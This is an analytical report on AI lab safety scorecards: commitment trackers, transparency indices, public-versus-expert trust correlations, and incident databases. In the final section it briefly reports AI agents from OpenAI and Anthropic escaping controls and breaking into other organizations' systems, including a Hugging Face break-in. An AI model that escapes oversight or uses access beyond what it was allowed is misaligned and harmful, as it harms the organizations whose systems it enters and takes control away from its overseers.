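The average score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier but above the 2023 average of 37. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) presents the fall as a sign that the industry is withholding key information. That may be true, but some of the 17-point drop probably occurred because the researchers made several indicators harder and added four companies (DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney).

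Kevin Klyman, one of the researchers who worked on *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), took a job at Google, which the index scores. The researchers disclose that he started in October 2025, after they had finalized the scores, and that a colleague independently reviewed his contributions.

### The Berkeley assessment

In April 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley assessed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta against high-priority practices for managing the risks of general-purpose AI. eWeek reported that the companies followed the practices to varying degrees and that the researchers called for stronger documentation and controls, including for assessing risks and managing models after release.

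Like SaferAI, the Berkeley team started from a list of what good risk management involves, so its assessment bears more directly on safety than a transparency index does. But eWeek doesn't mention the team having access to internal records. If the team relied on what the companies publish, an unsafe lab could have done well by describing practices that it follows only loosely. A careful lab that published little would probably have done badly, since the improvements the researchers asked for included better documentation.

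## How do trackers check whether labs did what they promised?

Trackers break each pledge into small questions and look for public evidence on each one. This works well for checking whether a lab published a document, less well for judging whether the document is any good, and badly for finding out whether the lab did what the document says. In the most detailed check of the 2023 White House commitments, OpenAI scored 83 percent and the average company scored just over 50 percent. But a company that kept a promise without saying so in public got no credit for it.

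### Turning a pledge into a checklist

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the eight commitments into 30 "indicators". Each indicator is a phrase, quoted word for word, that describes something a company would do, and each has a rule for what evidence earns the point. For example, the promise of "protecting children" is too vague to check without such a rule. To earn that point, a company has to work with organizations that fight child sexual abuse material, and paying for outside research on the subject isn't enough.

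The rule is much narrower than the promise so that it can be checked. Meta got the point for its partnerships with two such organizations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting child sexual exploitation there. The researchers knew this, but they decided to credit any step that fitted a commitment, even if the company was also doing the opposite, so that they could treat every company alike.

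The researchers scored each of 16 companies 1 or 0 on 30 indicators, for a total of 480 decisions. They used only material that the companies had published by 31 December 2024, such as blog posts, system cards and policies, and ignored leaks, news reports and outside analysis. They also used an AI search tool to find documents they had missed.

Two members of Wang and colleagues' team scored all 480 pairs separately and agreed on 363, or 76 percent. The whole team then settled the rest. Wang and colleagues call the 76 percent "substantial agreement", which seems generous, since two people answering yes-or-no questions by coin toss would agree about half the time. They attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments. They published every score with the reason for it, so a company can dispute a specific score.

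### One commitment, from wording to score

The commitment on protecting model weights produced three indicators.

| What companies promised | What earns the point | Who earned it |
|---|---|---|
| To keep the weights in "an appropriately secure environment" | Controls that protect the weights specifically; general cloud security doesn't count | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon |
| To set up "a robust insider threat detection program" | A program that covers the company's models or AI services | Anthropic |
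| To limit access to people "whose job function requires it" | Limits on access to the weights, not just to code or data | OpenAI, Microsoft, Google |

OpenAI had described secure research environments and a service called AccessManager, which controls who can reach sensitive resources, including model weights. The researchers found nothing from OpenAI on insider threats, so it got two points out of three, or 67 percent. Anthropic also got 67 percent. It had written about its security controls for weights and mentioned an insider risk program, but when it described its access tools, it didn't say that they applied to the weights. Google got 33 percent, and Meta and Apple got zero.

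The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17 percent in the abstract and 22.9 percent in the results. They differ because of how Palantir was scored. In the detailed tables, the researchers gave Palantir all three points automatically because, as far as they knew, it didn't develop frontier models. The abstract includes Palantir among the eleven companies with zero. The other companies earned 8 of the 48 available points, or 17 percent, and Palantir's three bring the total to 11, or 22.9 percent. The lower figure is better to quote because the extra points have nothing to do with anyone's security. By either figure, companies did worse on this commitment than on any other.

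### The scores

The table shows six of the sixteen companies. The last column is a recount of the published scores on only the first four commitments: testing models for dangers, sharing information about risks, protecting weights, and rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

| Company | Overall | Protecting weights | First four commitments (out of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% | 67% | 11 |
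| Anthropic | 80.0% | 67% | 11 |
| Google | 76.7% | 33% | 7 |
| Microsoft | 73.3% | 67% | 8 |
| Meta | 66.7% | 0% | 6 |
| Apple | 13.3% | 0% | 1 |
| *Average of all 16* | 53.3% | 22.9% | 4.6 |

(The overall average is 52 percent in the abstract, and 54 percent in the abstract of the shorter conference version that Wang and colleagues published. The scores themselves give 53.3.)

OpenAI leads Anthropic by a single indicator, and that lead comes from commitments less closely tied to severe risks. The two companies tie on the first four commitments. OpenAI earned points that Anthropic didn't for a project to get cancer patients treated sooner, an AI course for schoolteachers, and its privacy policy. On public reporting, Anthropic scored seven out of seven and OpenAI scored five. The study is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI kept its safety promises better than Anthropic did.

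Google and Microsoft are just as hard to rank. Weighting each of the eight commitments equally, instead of each indicator, moves Microsoft ahead of Google, 74 percent to 72 percent.

Some companies also got points for a commitment that didn't apply to them. The commitment on watermarking AI-made images and sound has four indicators, and companies whose models produced neither, including Anthropic, got all four by default. Without those indicators, Anthropic's score would drop slightly, to 20 out of 26, or 77 percent. Watermarking has the highest average score of any commitment, at 92 percent, but half the companies had nothing to watermark.

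### What a zero means

A zero means that the researchers found no public document good enough to earn the point, so the company may have broken its promise or may have kept it without publishing enough evidence. IBM sells the kind of security services that the commitment to protect model weights calls for, but it got zero on all three indicators because it didn't clearly say that it used them on its own models. Salesforce, which also sells insider threat detection, got zero for the same reason. Google very likely has a program for catching insiders who steal from it, but it got no point for one either.

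Some companies got no credit for testing because they left out details. Apple described testing its models with both people and automated attacks, but it didn't say which risks the tests covered, so it got no credit for internal testing. IBM hired an outside firm to attack its model but got no point for external testing, because it gave too little information about the firm's methods. Cohere did get that point, for taking part in a public testing event.

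Counting silence as failure is rather harsh, because only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and that a company might have good reasons to keep its security arrangements private. But they argue that promises made so publicly deserve public evidence. They add that at least one company had publicly met each of the indicators for model-weight security, so the others could probably disclose more without making theft easier.

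That is a fair demand, but as the researchers acknowledge, it lets companies control their own scores by deciding what to publish.

A point doesn't prove good conduct either. Anthropic's point for an insider threat program is based on a passage in its Responsible Scaling Policy, so one of its promises is the evidence that it kept another. OpenAI's point for advancing safety research is based on its Preparedness Framework. Nobody checked whether either company was following its policy.

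A point also doesn't show that the promise changed what a company did. All sixteen companies got the point for reporting what their models can do, which they would surely have advertised anyway.

### Comparing early and late signers

Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. The researchers asked every company the same 30 questions with the same cut-off date, and didn't adjust the scores for when each had signed. The July 2023 group averaged 69.0 percent and the September group 44.6 percent. Apple scored 13.3 percent, but it deserves some leniency because it had signed only about five months before the cut-off.

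The other two groups had about 17 and 15 months, and two extra months can't explain a gap of 24 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that the commitments suited the early signers' businesses better. This is plausible, since the White House asked much the same of OpenAI as of Adobe, which makes design software.

The study can't separate signing early from belonging to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI. Six of the seven early signers are members, and they are also the six highest scorers, averaging 74.4 percent, compared with 40.7 percent for the other companies. The seventh early signer, Inflection, isn't a member and scored 37 percent. One company is weak evidence, but its score suggests that signing early matters less than being a large developer with plenty of published material.

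Membership also earns points directly, because the researchers accepted it as evidence that a company shares information with other companies and has joined a forum that shares information about risks. Together these are worth 2 of the 30 points, or nearly 7 percentage points, so part of the members' lead comes from membership itself.

### The Seoul Commitment Tracker

The Seoul commitments are easier to check, because the sixteen original signatories promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. The Midas Project (2025), a non-profit that campaigns for responsible AI development, published a tracker that month grading each company. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. Ten of the sixteen, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, hadn't publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. The Midas Project also faulted the rest,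 including OpenAI and Microsoft, for vague and incomplete risk thresholds.

Six of the original sixteen had no framework for severe risks at the deadline: IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. All six still lacked one when METR compiled its undated list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung's policy covered only AI that runs on devices. These are probably the six companies that got an F.

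The other ten were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. All seem to have published at least a draft by about the deadline. If so, about four of the ten companies that failed had a document that the tracker found incomplete, including Meta and xAI.

Trackers have to judge whether a promise has been kept. In its framework, Meta promised protection against theft only as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Google said in its own that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other companies did something similar. A strict reader could say that such conditional promises don't fulfill the Seoul commitment, while a lenient one could say that the companies did what they had agreed to do by publishing a framework.

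The tracker's author told readers not to take the grades too seriously. He described them as one opinionated view of how good the policies were as written and, where there was evidence, as carried out. Readers can easily miss that advice when they come across the grades elsewhere. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations agency for telecommunications, cites the tracker in its account of the Seoul commitments.

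The author planned to update the tracker as companies published and revised their policies. The number of companies with a published framework has barely changed. According to METR's list, twelve of the twenty companies that have now joined the commitments have published one. The twelve include two of the four late joiners, Nvidia and Magic, but not 01.AI or Minimax. Mistral and Z.ai still had none in the summer of 2026, more than a year late.

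### Published, adequate, acted on

A letter grade for keeping a promise can combine three different findings: whether the company published something, whether what it published was adequate, and whether the company acted on it. The table shows what each check covers.

| Check | Published something? | Is it adequate? | Acted on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's list | Yes | No | No |
| SaferAI's ratings | Only companies that had | Yes | No |
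| The Midas Project's tracker | Yes | Yes | Where there is evidence |
| White House study | Yes | Only against a minimum | As the company describes it |

METR states that listing a policy isn't an endorsement of its substance. The Seoul tracker uses a single letter grade to cover whether a company has a policy, how strong it is, and whether the company follows it. A reader who sees only a C can't tell whether the company wrote a weak policy and followed it or wrote a strong one and ignored it, and the second is much more worrying.

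The same company can pass one check and fail another. xAI, for example, has published a safety framework, but it released Grok 4 without the test results it had committed to share.

Stelling and colleagues, who produced SaferAI's ratings, found that vague commitments in the frameworks make it hard to tell whether companies have kept them. For example, a lab that promises to test "regularly" could say it kept that promise whether it tests once a week or once a year.

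California's SB 53 makes checking somewhat easier. *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), by the law firm Skadden, states that large developers must "write, implement and publicly publish" a framework. Anyone can check whether a company has put one on its website. Anthropic, for example, has published a Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with the law. Another law firm, McGuireWoods (2025), lists the subjects a framework must address, including risk thresholds, cybersecurity, the use of outside evaluators and incident response. A tracker could quickly turn that list into indicators. The law also requires a review at least once a year, but outsiders can confirm that it took place only if the company tells them.

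Whether a lab implements its promises matters most, but a tracker can check very little of this from public documents. It would need test logs, access records or staff interviews, which regulators in California and the EU are better placed to get than any watchdog.

Labs also keep rewriting their own frameworks, which makes it harder to track whether they follow them. METR's *Published company policies* records the successive versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3.0 came out in February 2026, two more followed in April and another in May, and the policy has since reached version 3.4. Anyone checking Anthropic's conduct has to decide which version to hold it to. A tracker that uses the current version can't fault a company for breaking a promise it has already deleted, but one that uses the original could fault it for dropping a rule that turned out to be pointless.

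The AI Safety Index's reviewers took the stricter view of the weakened pause commitments and called them "moving the goalposts", Axios reported. The White House and Seoul pledges are vague, but they have an advantage here because no single company can edit them.

Wang and colleagues propose that companies report, six months after making a public commitment, on what they did about each part of it. They praise Anthropic for keeping a web page that lists each of its commitments beside the steps it has taken. The page is Anthropic's own account, and the researchers didn't treat it as proof. But it gives outsiders specific claims to test, which most of the sixteen companies didn't provide.

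## How far do the public and the experts disagree, and why?

The public and the experts agree moderately well on how the main AI labs compare. On a scale from -1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order), their agreement is about 0.64 among all US adults and 0.77 among adults with an opinion. Only six companies appear on both lists, so either figure could be due to chance. They differ most over Google, which the public ranks first and the experts third, and Anthropic, which the experts rank first but most people have no opinion about. Google probably benefits from the reputation of its other products, while Anthropic ranks lower with the public because so few people know it.

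### Working out the agreement

A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings of the same items agree. To calculate it, rank the companies on each list, take the difference between each company's two ranks, square the differences and add them up. Then:

rank correlation = 1 − (6 × sum of squared differences) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of companies. With six companies, the denominator is 6 × 35 = 210. If the two orders are identical, every difference is zero and the result is 1. Because the differences are squared, one big disagreement counts for more than several small ones.

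The table uses net trust from Laughlin and scores from the July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index. The ranks in parentheses cover only these six companies. Anthropic and Meta AI tie for third among all adults, so each is ranked 3.5.

| Company | Net trust, all adults | Net trust, those with an opinion | Index score | Squared difference, all adults | Squared difference, those with an opinion |
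|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Gemini) | +23 (1) | +43 (1) | 2.01 (3) | 4 | 4 |
| OpenAI | +9 (2) | +16 (3) | 2.28 (2) | 0 | 1 |
| Anthropic | +8 (3.5) | about +30 (2) | 2.66 (1) | 6.25 | 1 |
| Meta (Meta AI) | +8 (3.5) | +12 (4) | 1.32 (4) | 0.25 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0 (5) | 0 (5) | 0.47 (6) | 1 | 1 |
| xAI | about -2 (6) | about -10 (6) | 0.65 (5) | 1 | 1 |
| *Sum* | | | | 12.5 | 8 |

All adults: 1 − (6 × 12.5) ÷ 210 = 0.64

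Those with an opinion: 1 − (6 × 8) ÷ 210 = 0.77

The second figure is higher because Anthropic rises to second place, which cuts its squared difference from 6.25 to 1.

### How much the figures can bear

Six companies can be ranked in 720 orders, and 37 of those correlate with the experts' ranking at 0.77 or higher. A random order would therefore do so about one time in 20. Statisticians usually count equally strong disagreement as well, which doubles the chance to about one in ten. By that count, a list of six companies needs a correlation of about 0.89 to meet the usual standard of one in 20. Neither figure is that high, so the data are compatible with real agreement and with none.

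Small changes in the data also change the correlations a lot. The tie between Anthropic and Meta AI comes from rounded percentages. The correlation for all adults would be 0.71 if Anthropic were slightly ahead and 0.54 if it were slightly behind. Using the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 edition, which scored xAI slightly above Meta, lowers the correlations to 0.50 and 0.66. Morning Consult's figures are from March and April 2026, between the two editions, so neither edition is obviously the right one to use.

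Another problem is that the poll asked about Gemini and Meta AI, which are products, while the experts graded the companies behind them. Replacing OpenAI's net trust of +9 with ChatGPT's +18 would leave OpenAI second among all adults. But among people with an opinion, ChatGPT might pass Anthropic, which would lower the rank correlation from 0.77 to 0.71.

The correlation changes most when the scorecard is changed. The index doesn't grade Microsoft, whose Copilot is almost as trusted as Gemini. SaferAI did score Microsoft's safety framework, placing it below those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. Comparing the polls with SaferAI's scores for those five companies and xAI gives a correlation of 0.04 among all adults and 0.14 among those with an opinion. DeepSeek is left out because it had no framework to score. The 0.64 correlation with the index therefore shouldn't be quoted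 as the public's level of agreement with experts in general.

### Company by company

In Verasight's June 2026 survey, 46 percent of those who had heard of at least one AI tool had used Google's Gemini in the past 30 days, about the same share as had used ChatGPT and five times the share that had used Claude. The index's reviewers looked at how Google governs safety, which even daily users of Gemini may never learn about. They found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement, and they found no internal or external audit of its safety framework.

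Anthropic's net trust is low mostly because fewer people have a view of it than of Gemini. If as many people had a view of Anthropic, and they split between trust and distrust as those with a view do now, its net trust would be about +16, second to Gemini. But people who don't yet have a view might well be less friendly, since those who already know an AI lab are an unusual group.

The public and the index's reviewers also judged Anthropic's military work somewhat differently. Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) found praise across party lines for the company's refusal of the Pentagon's demands. The question described the refusal, so some respondents were reacting to news they had just heard. The reviewers also credited Anthropic for its limits on surveillance, but faulted it for a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab during the US campaign against Iran.

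**Meta.** Meta AI's net trust is similar to Anthropic's, but Meta AI has more in common with Gemini. Equal shares of adults trust Meta AI and Gemini, but twice as many distrust Meta AI. The experts gave Meta about half of Anthropic's score. Members of the public who have an opinion rank Meta fourth, as the experts do.

**xAI and DeepSeek.** The public and the experts both rank these two at the bottom and disagree only about which is last. The two labs are just 2 points apart on net trust and 0.18 apart on the index. xAI is the clearest case of the public and the experts sharing an objection. Both condemned the use of Grok to make sexual images of people without their consent, and many of the people Slingshot Strategies asked about it blamed Elon Musk personally. No such shared objection to DeepSeek is evident. Its failing grade is due in large part to how little it publishes, which is unlikely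 to trouble many poll respondents.

OpenAI ranks second both in the poll of all adults and on the experts' list, and it is the only company whose ranks match exactly. The match is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because OpenAI's lead over Anthropic and Meta AI in the poll is only one point.

### Both sides are harsh on the industry

The public and the experts agree more about the industry as a whole. Laughlin reports that, of the 198 brand categories Morning Consult tracks, AI has the tenth-highest level of distrust among people who know the brands. Only 12 percent of Americans agreed that the leaders of AI companies are generally credible and trustworthy. A third agreed that the companies dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns about risk, which is similar to the index panel's complaint about reassuring messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. Gallup also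 found that Americans' views of AI became less favorable in 2026 after improving for two years.

The experts have never given any lab more than a C+. Letter grades can't be converted into points of net trust, so the two measures can't show which side is harsher overall. But the experts give low marks to the individual labs as well as the industry, while the public distrusts "AI companies" and still gives most of the brands a positive score.

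Public opinion also varies widely by income. Adults earning over $100,000 gave AI companies a net score of +11 for using AI responsibly, while those earning under $50,000 gave them -22. That 33-point gap is larger than the gap between the most and least trusted of the six brands.

### Do the scorecards agree with one another?

The experts don't all rank the same lab first. OpenAI leads on the White House commitments, while Anthropic leads on the index and on SaferAI's ratings.

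| Company | AI Safety Index | SaferAI | White House commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34% | 80.0% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33% | 83.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 20% | 76.7% |
| Meta | 1.32 | 21% | 66.7% |
| xAI | 0.65 | 16% | – |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | – | – |

(The White House study scored Google as a whole.)

The disagreements are small. OpenAI's lead on the White House commitments is one indicator out of 30, and Anthropic's lead on SaferAI's ratings is one percentage point. The rank correlation between the index and SaferAI is 0.90 for the five companies they share. It is 0.80 between the index and the White House study and 0.60 between SaferAI and the White House study, but both of these figures are based on four companies, too few for even a perfect correlation to be statistically significant by the usual standard.

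The scores also come from different dates. The White House study uses evidence collected through the end of 2024, and the SaferAI scores here are from 2025. The Future of Life Institute lists July 2026 as SaferAI's most recent update, so SaferAI's current ratings may differ.

Three groups put Anthropic and OpenAI on top, but they didn't work independently, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had. The index uses SaferAI's indicators for its safety-framework domain, and SaferAI also gave the institute the evidence it had collected. The index's indicator on technical safety research starts from the list kept by AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman's scorecard, and adds newer research and companies he didn't cover. The institute's reviewers did all the grading themselves, but if SaferAI missed an important passage in a lab's framework, the reviewers could easily have missed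 it too.

This borrowed material makes up about a fifth of the index, if every indicator counts equally within its domain. Leaving out both affected domains, safety frameworks and existential safety, and averaging the other four letter grades gives this order:

| Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.83 | 2.25 | 2.18 | 1.15 | 0.43 | 0.35 |

The order is unchanged, so Anthropic's first place doesn't depend on the borrowed material. But OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind nearly disappears, and because the letter grades are rounded, Google DeepMind could actually be ahead.

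All these groups also read the same company documents, which is a more serious dependence. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, was used as evidence in the index, SaferAI's ratings and the White House study. If that policy makes Anthropic look more careful than it is, all three scorecards are wrong in the same direction, and their agreement does not guard against the error. The groups share some people and methods too. Wang and colleagues modeled their White House scoring on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, and two of the four researchers, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, worked on both.

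Experts who work separately can disagree sharply. An archived copy of AI Lab Watch by Stein-Perlman (2025) scores labs on how well they plan for dangerous capabilities arriving soon, with Google DeepMind at 26 percent, Anthropic at 14 and OpenAI at 0. A year later the index's panel graded roughly the same subject, existential safety, and put Google DeepMind below both Anthropic and OpenAI. On sharing information about risks, Stein-Perlman gave xAI 28 percent and Google DeepMind 13, whereas the panel gave xAI a D and Google DeepMind a B- for information sharing. The labs may have changed in that year, and the categories don't match exactly. For instance, the panel's information-sharing category includes publishing system prompts.

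### Are people answering a different question?

The simplest explanation for the gap is that the public isn't thinking about catastrophic risk. In the Anthropic Public Record, Anthropic's survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, the most common fears were losing jobs to AI (64 percent) and becoming mentally dependent on it (56 percent). Neither problem affects a company's grade in the Future of Life Institute's index, because none of the 37 indicators covers jobs and the institute says its grades leave out harms such as the erosion of users' "cognitive independence."

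A newer survey complicates this. Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety* surveyed 1,000 adults in August 2026, and 72 percent favored slowing AI development so that each model could be evaluated more carefully. Among supporters, 21 percent most wanted companies to address data privacy and security, while 20 percent chose AI safety, loss of control, or harm caused by AI. Only 10 percent chose job loss.

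So people do care about severe risks when the question brings them to mind. But "AI causing harm" is a broad phrase that could cover a chatbot's bad medical advice as well as a bioweapon. A question about pausing AI also steers people toward dangers that a pause might prevent, whereas it is less obvious how more careful evaluation would save jobs.

The index offers another way to test this explanation. If people judge companies by everyday harms, the public's ranking should match the panel's grades for current harms better than its grades for existential safety, and it does. Among people with an opinion, and allowing for tied grades, the correlation is 0.88 with current harms and 0.74 with existential safety. Among all adults, it is 0.70 and 0.64. With only six companies, these differences are far too small to show whether the explanation is right.

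The difference in questions probably explains why the public's reasons differ from the experts', but it doesn't explain why Google in particular comes out so far ahead.

### Do people simply know too little?

Lack of information clearly matters for Anthropic, whose higher rank among people with an opinion accounts for the rise in the correlation.

Ignorance doesn't explain the rest of the gap, because the public and the experts don't agree most about the best-known companies. Nearly every voter surveyed by Alvarez and colleagues had heard of Google and few had heard of xAI, yet the public ranks Google two places away from its expert rank and xAI only one. Nearly everyone also knows Meta, and the public ranks it almost exactly where the experts do.

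People can have heard of Google without knowing who can halt a Gemini release, which limits this test. A better test would show people a short, neutral summary of each lab's safety work and then ask them to rank the labs. If their rankings moved closer to the experts', a lack of information would be the main cause of the disagreement. No such study seems to exist.

### Reputation from other products and from politics

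Google's position is easier to explain by its existing reputation. Giles reports in *Which companies have the best and worst reputations, according to Americans?* that Alphabet, Google's parent, had a "very good" score in the 2026 Axios Harris ranking. Meta and X Corp., the company behind Musk's social network, did worse. Axios' *Americans don't trust social media companies with AI* (2024) had already described the same divide between companies leading in AI and companies known mainly for social media.

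Microsoft and OpenAI were close partners but had different reputations, which suggests that people don't judge companies by their technology alone. Axios' *X vs. Nvidia* (2024) gave Microsoft a reputation score of 77.5, in 18th place, and OpenAI 71.8, in 68th. It concluded that the public saw them as "substantially different outfits". Two years later, Copilot's net trust was 12 points above OpenAI's.

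OpenAI was 68th again in the 2026 Harris ranking, although its score on the AI Safety Index had risen from 1.32 to 2.31 in the meantime. Both Harris and the institute changed their methods over that period, so the comparison is rough, but there is no sign that the public noticed what the experts thought had improved.

Politics also affects reputation. Companies with smaller partisan gaps in their ratings generally scored higher in 2026, according to Axios, and Anthropic had one of the smallest gaps. The Harris Poll argues that people increasingly judge AI companies by whose interests they appear to serve. People can have good reasons for their views on that without knowing anything about a lab's testing.

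Reputation raises Google above its expert rank in public opinion, but it also lowers Meta and xAI, which the experts grade low too, so it doesn't always pull the public away from the experts. It can also be relevant to safety. The experts also counted the jury finding over children's safety against Meta, and how a company treated teenagers on one product is some evidence of how it will treat users of the next.

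### Do the scorecards cause part of the gap?

The public's ranking may also differ from the experts' because the experts are missing something. This is most plausible for Google. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* took points off for cautious wording, and the White House study took points off for publishing too little about insider threats. Neither deduction shows that Google's practice is poor. The index's reviewers credited Google DeepMind's framework for the way it sets security levels, but they couldn't assess how well any lab protects its model weights. If outsiders could inspect the labs' security, Google might well move up in the experts' rankings.

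Disclosure is less helpful in explaining Anthropic's lead, since Anthropic stays first on the index without the information-sharing grades.

Experts also choose what to grade according to their priorities. In *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, Stein-Perlman says he collected actions that labs should take to improve safety, then evaluated the labs against that list. A newer scorecard, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), instead tests whether models refuse harmful requests, such as help with a cyberattack, while still answering harmless ones. It leaves out bias, manipulation and data privacy, on the grounds that the right answer in those areas depends on judgment or context. The company plans to add more areas later.

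That is a sensible way to build a test with clear answers, but the first version omits privacy, one of the public's main concerns, as a result and provides little information about how a lab is run. Artificial Analysis developed the underlying list of risks with Microsoft and Nvidia, and industry partners helped identify which harms mattered most. Poll respondents would probably have put misinformation and jobs near the top of such a list.

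None of the four explanations is enough alone. Lack of information explains most of Anthropic's low position among all adults. Reputation best explains Google's high position, though factors the scorecards don't capture perhaps contribute too. Differences in the questions people are answering explain their reasons better than their rankings. These are judgments about which explanation fits each of six companies, and adding a seventh could change them.

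### The best case for each side

The public has more experience using AI products than any expert panel. Millions of people use them at work and at home, and they see the false answers and the fake videos. Hardly any of them will read a lab's safety framework, so a well-written one won't change their judgment.

Some of the experts' comments support the public's focus on present harms. One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute's index called the labs' definition of dangerous capabilities "overly narrow" and out of touch with the reality of risks, including deaths. The same part of the report warns of "safety-washing", in which companies promote their products as safer than the alternatives when the differences on the largest risks are marginal. If the differences are that small, ignoring the rankings and distrusting the whole industry isn't much of a mistake.

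The experts' best argument is that they looked at the right evidence for the risks that could kill the most people. Experience with a product is a poor guide to a disaster that hasn't happened yet, because a lab that has treated its users well could still release something dangerous. The experts also publish their evidence, so critics can check a grade against the documents, but they can't check why a survey respondent trusts Gemini "a lot".

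Experts can also find problems that a user never would. For example, the panel reported that xAI had no procedure connecting a breach of its danger thresholds to a decision about releasing the model. Customers would not learn this from using Grok, even if its answers were excellent.

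## Do public trust or expert grades predict incidents?

No published study seems to have tested whether public trust or expert grades predict which AI labs will have safety incidents, and the events of 2026 don't settle the question. The experts had one success. In December 2025 the AI Safety Index's reviewers gave xAI the only F for current harms, and within weeks people were using its Grok chatbot to make sexual images of real women and children on a huge scale. But Anthropic and OpenAI, which had the highest overall scores, later disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems. The two labs may have had more such incidents than their competitors, or may have looked harder and reported more.

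### What a fair test needs

To test whether scores predict incidents, the scores have to come before the incidents. The December 2025 index is a good candidate because the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for it on 8 November 2025. But its reviewers already knew about some earlier harms. They advised OpenAI to do more to prevent suicides and to "act less adversarially toward alleged victims", so a later lawsuit of the same kind would partly confirm what they already knew.

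The researchers would also need one rule for counting incidents. In 2026, for example, a father sued Google over his son's suicide in October 2025. That case falls before the index's cut-off if they count by the date of death, and after it if they count by the date of the lawsuit.

Next, they would have to weight incidents by severity. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, has one entry for Scarlett Johansson's complaint that an OpenAI voice sounded like hers and one for a school shooting in British Columbia whose suspect had described gun violence to ChatGPT. A simple count treats the two as equal. Researchers at CSET devised a scheme that separates tangible harms from intangible ones and actual harms from potential ones. But *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reports that only 214 of the database's incidents had these labels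 at the time.

Finally, the researchers would need to adjust for how many people use each lab's models and how willing each lab is to report its own failures. Even a perfect test would have little statistical power, because with the eight labs in the December index, the rank correlation between grades and incidents would have to reach about 0.74 to be significant by the usual standard.

Existing research covers only parts of this question. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, compares incidents with usage for frontier AI as a whole, not for individual labs. In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI says that closing the gap between the median company and the best practices could substantially improve safety, "assuming Framework quality correlates with risk reduction", but doesn't test that assumption.

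### How the databases count incidents

Anyone can submit a news report to the AI Incident Database. Editors decide whether AI was involved closely enough to include the event, and they combine reports of the same event into one entry. The entry for a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, for example, draws on 46 reports. Editors also record who developed the system, who deployed it and who was harmed. These labels can be surprising, as when the database lists OpenAI as harmed by the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's own models carried out.

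Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports 362 incidents in the database for 2025, up from 233 in 2024. According to the report, the coverage favors English-language media and prominent events. The database's editor, Daniel Atherton, told TIME that some of the growth reflects more attention from journalists (Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*).

The totals also depend on what interests the editors. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes 148 entries added to the database between May and July. About 15 concern Kosovo because he had decided to search its local press. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harms occur in a country or involve a company.

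The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs an almost entirely automated monitor of AI incidents and hazards. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it starts with a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day. OpenAI's language models then sort AI-related events into incidents, where a system led to actual harm, and hazards, where it plausibly could have. Using these models could be a conflict of interest when an event involves OpenAI, though there's no evidence that it biases the results. In January 2026 alone, the monitor recorded 435 incidents, more than the AI Incident Database had for all of 2025.

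A long-running story can also enter the monitor more than once. The monitor gathers articles for four days after an event, and the OECD says later ones are likely to become a separate event. One entry describes agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaping controls and reaching real systems. It is listed under 14 September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face break-in, and under Israel, perhaps because an article appeared there. Anyone counting incidents by lab would have to find and correct entries like this by hand.

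Few sources count incidents by company. One is an undated analysis by MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses language models to classify the AI Incident Database's reports. Among incidents involving the ten developers that appear most often, OpenAI accounted for 14 percent and Meta for 10 percent. But the developer was unknown in almost half of all reported incidents. Atherton told Booth that Meta gets named when scams circulate on Facebook or Instagram, while nobody reports which tool the scammers used. Some of Meta's share may therefore reflect its social networks more than its AI models.

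The titles in Atherton's roundup allow a rough count of incidents by lab. Among incidents 1471 to 1592, OpenAI or its models appear in eleven titles, Grok in five, Gemini in three and Claude in one. But ChatGPT's mobile audience in early March was about 60 times Claude's, so Claude had over five times more incidents per mobile user than ChatGPT. Both comparisons are weak. Claude's rate rests on a single court filing with invented quotations, and mobile users are a poor measure of exposure for a product that many people use on a computer at work.

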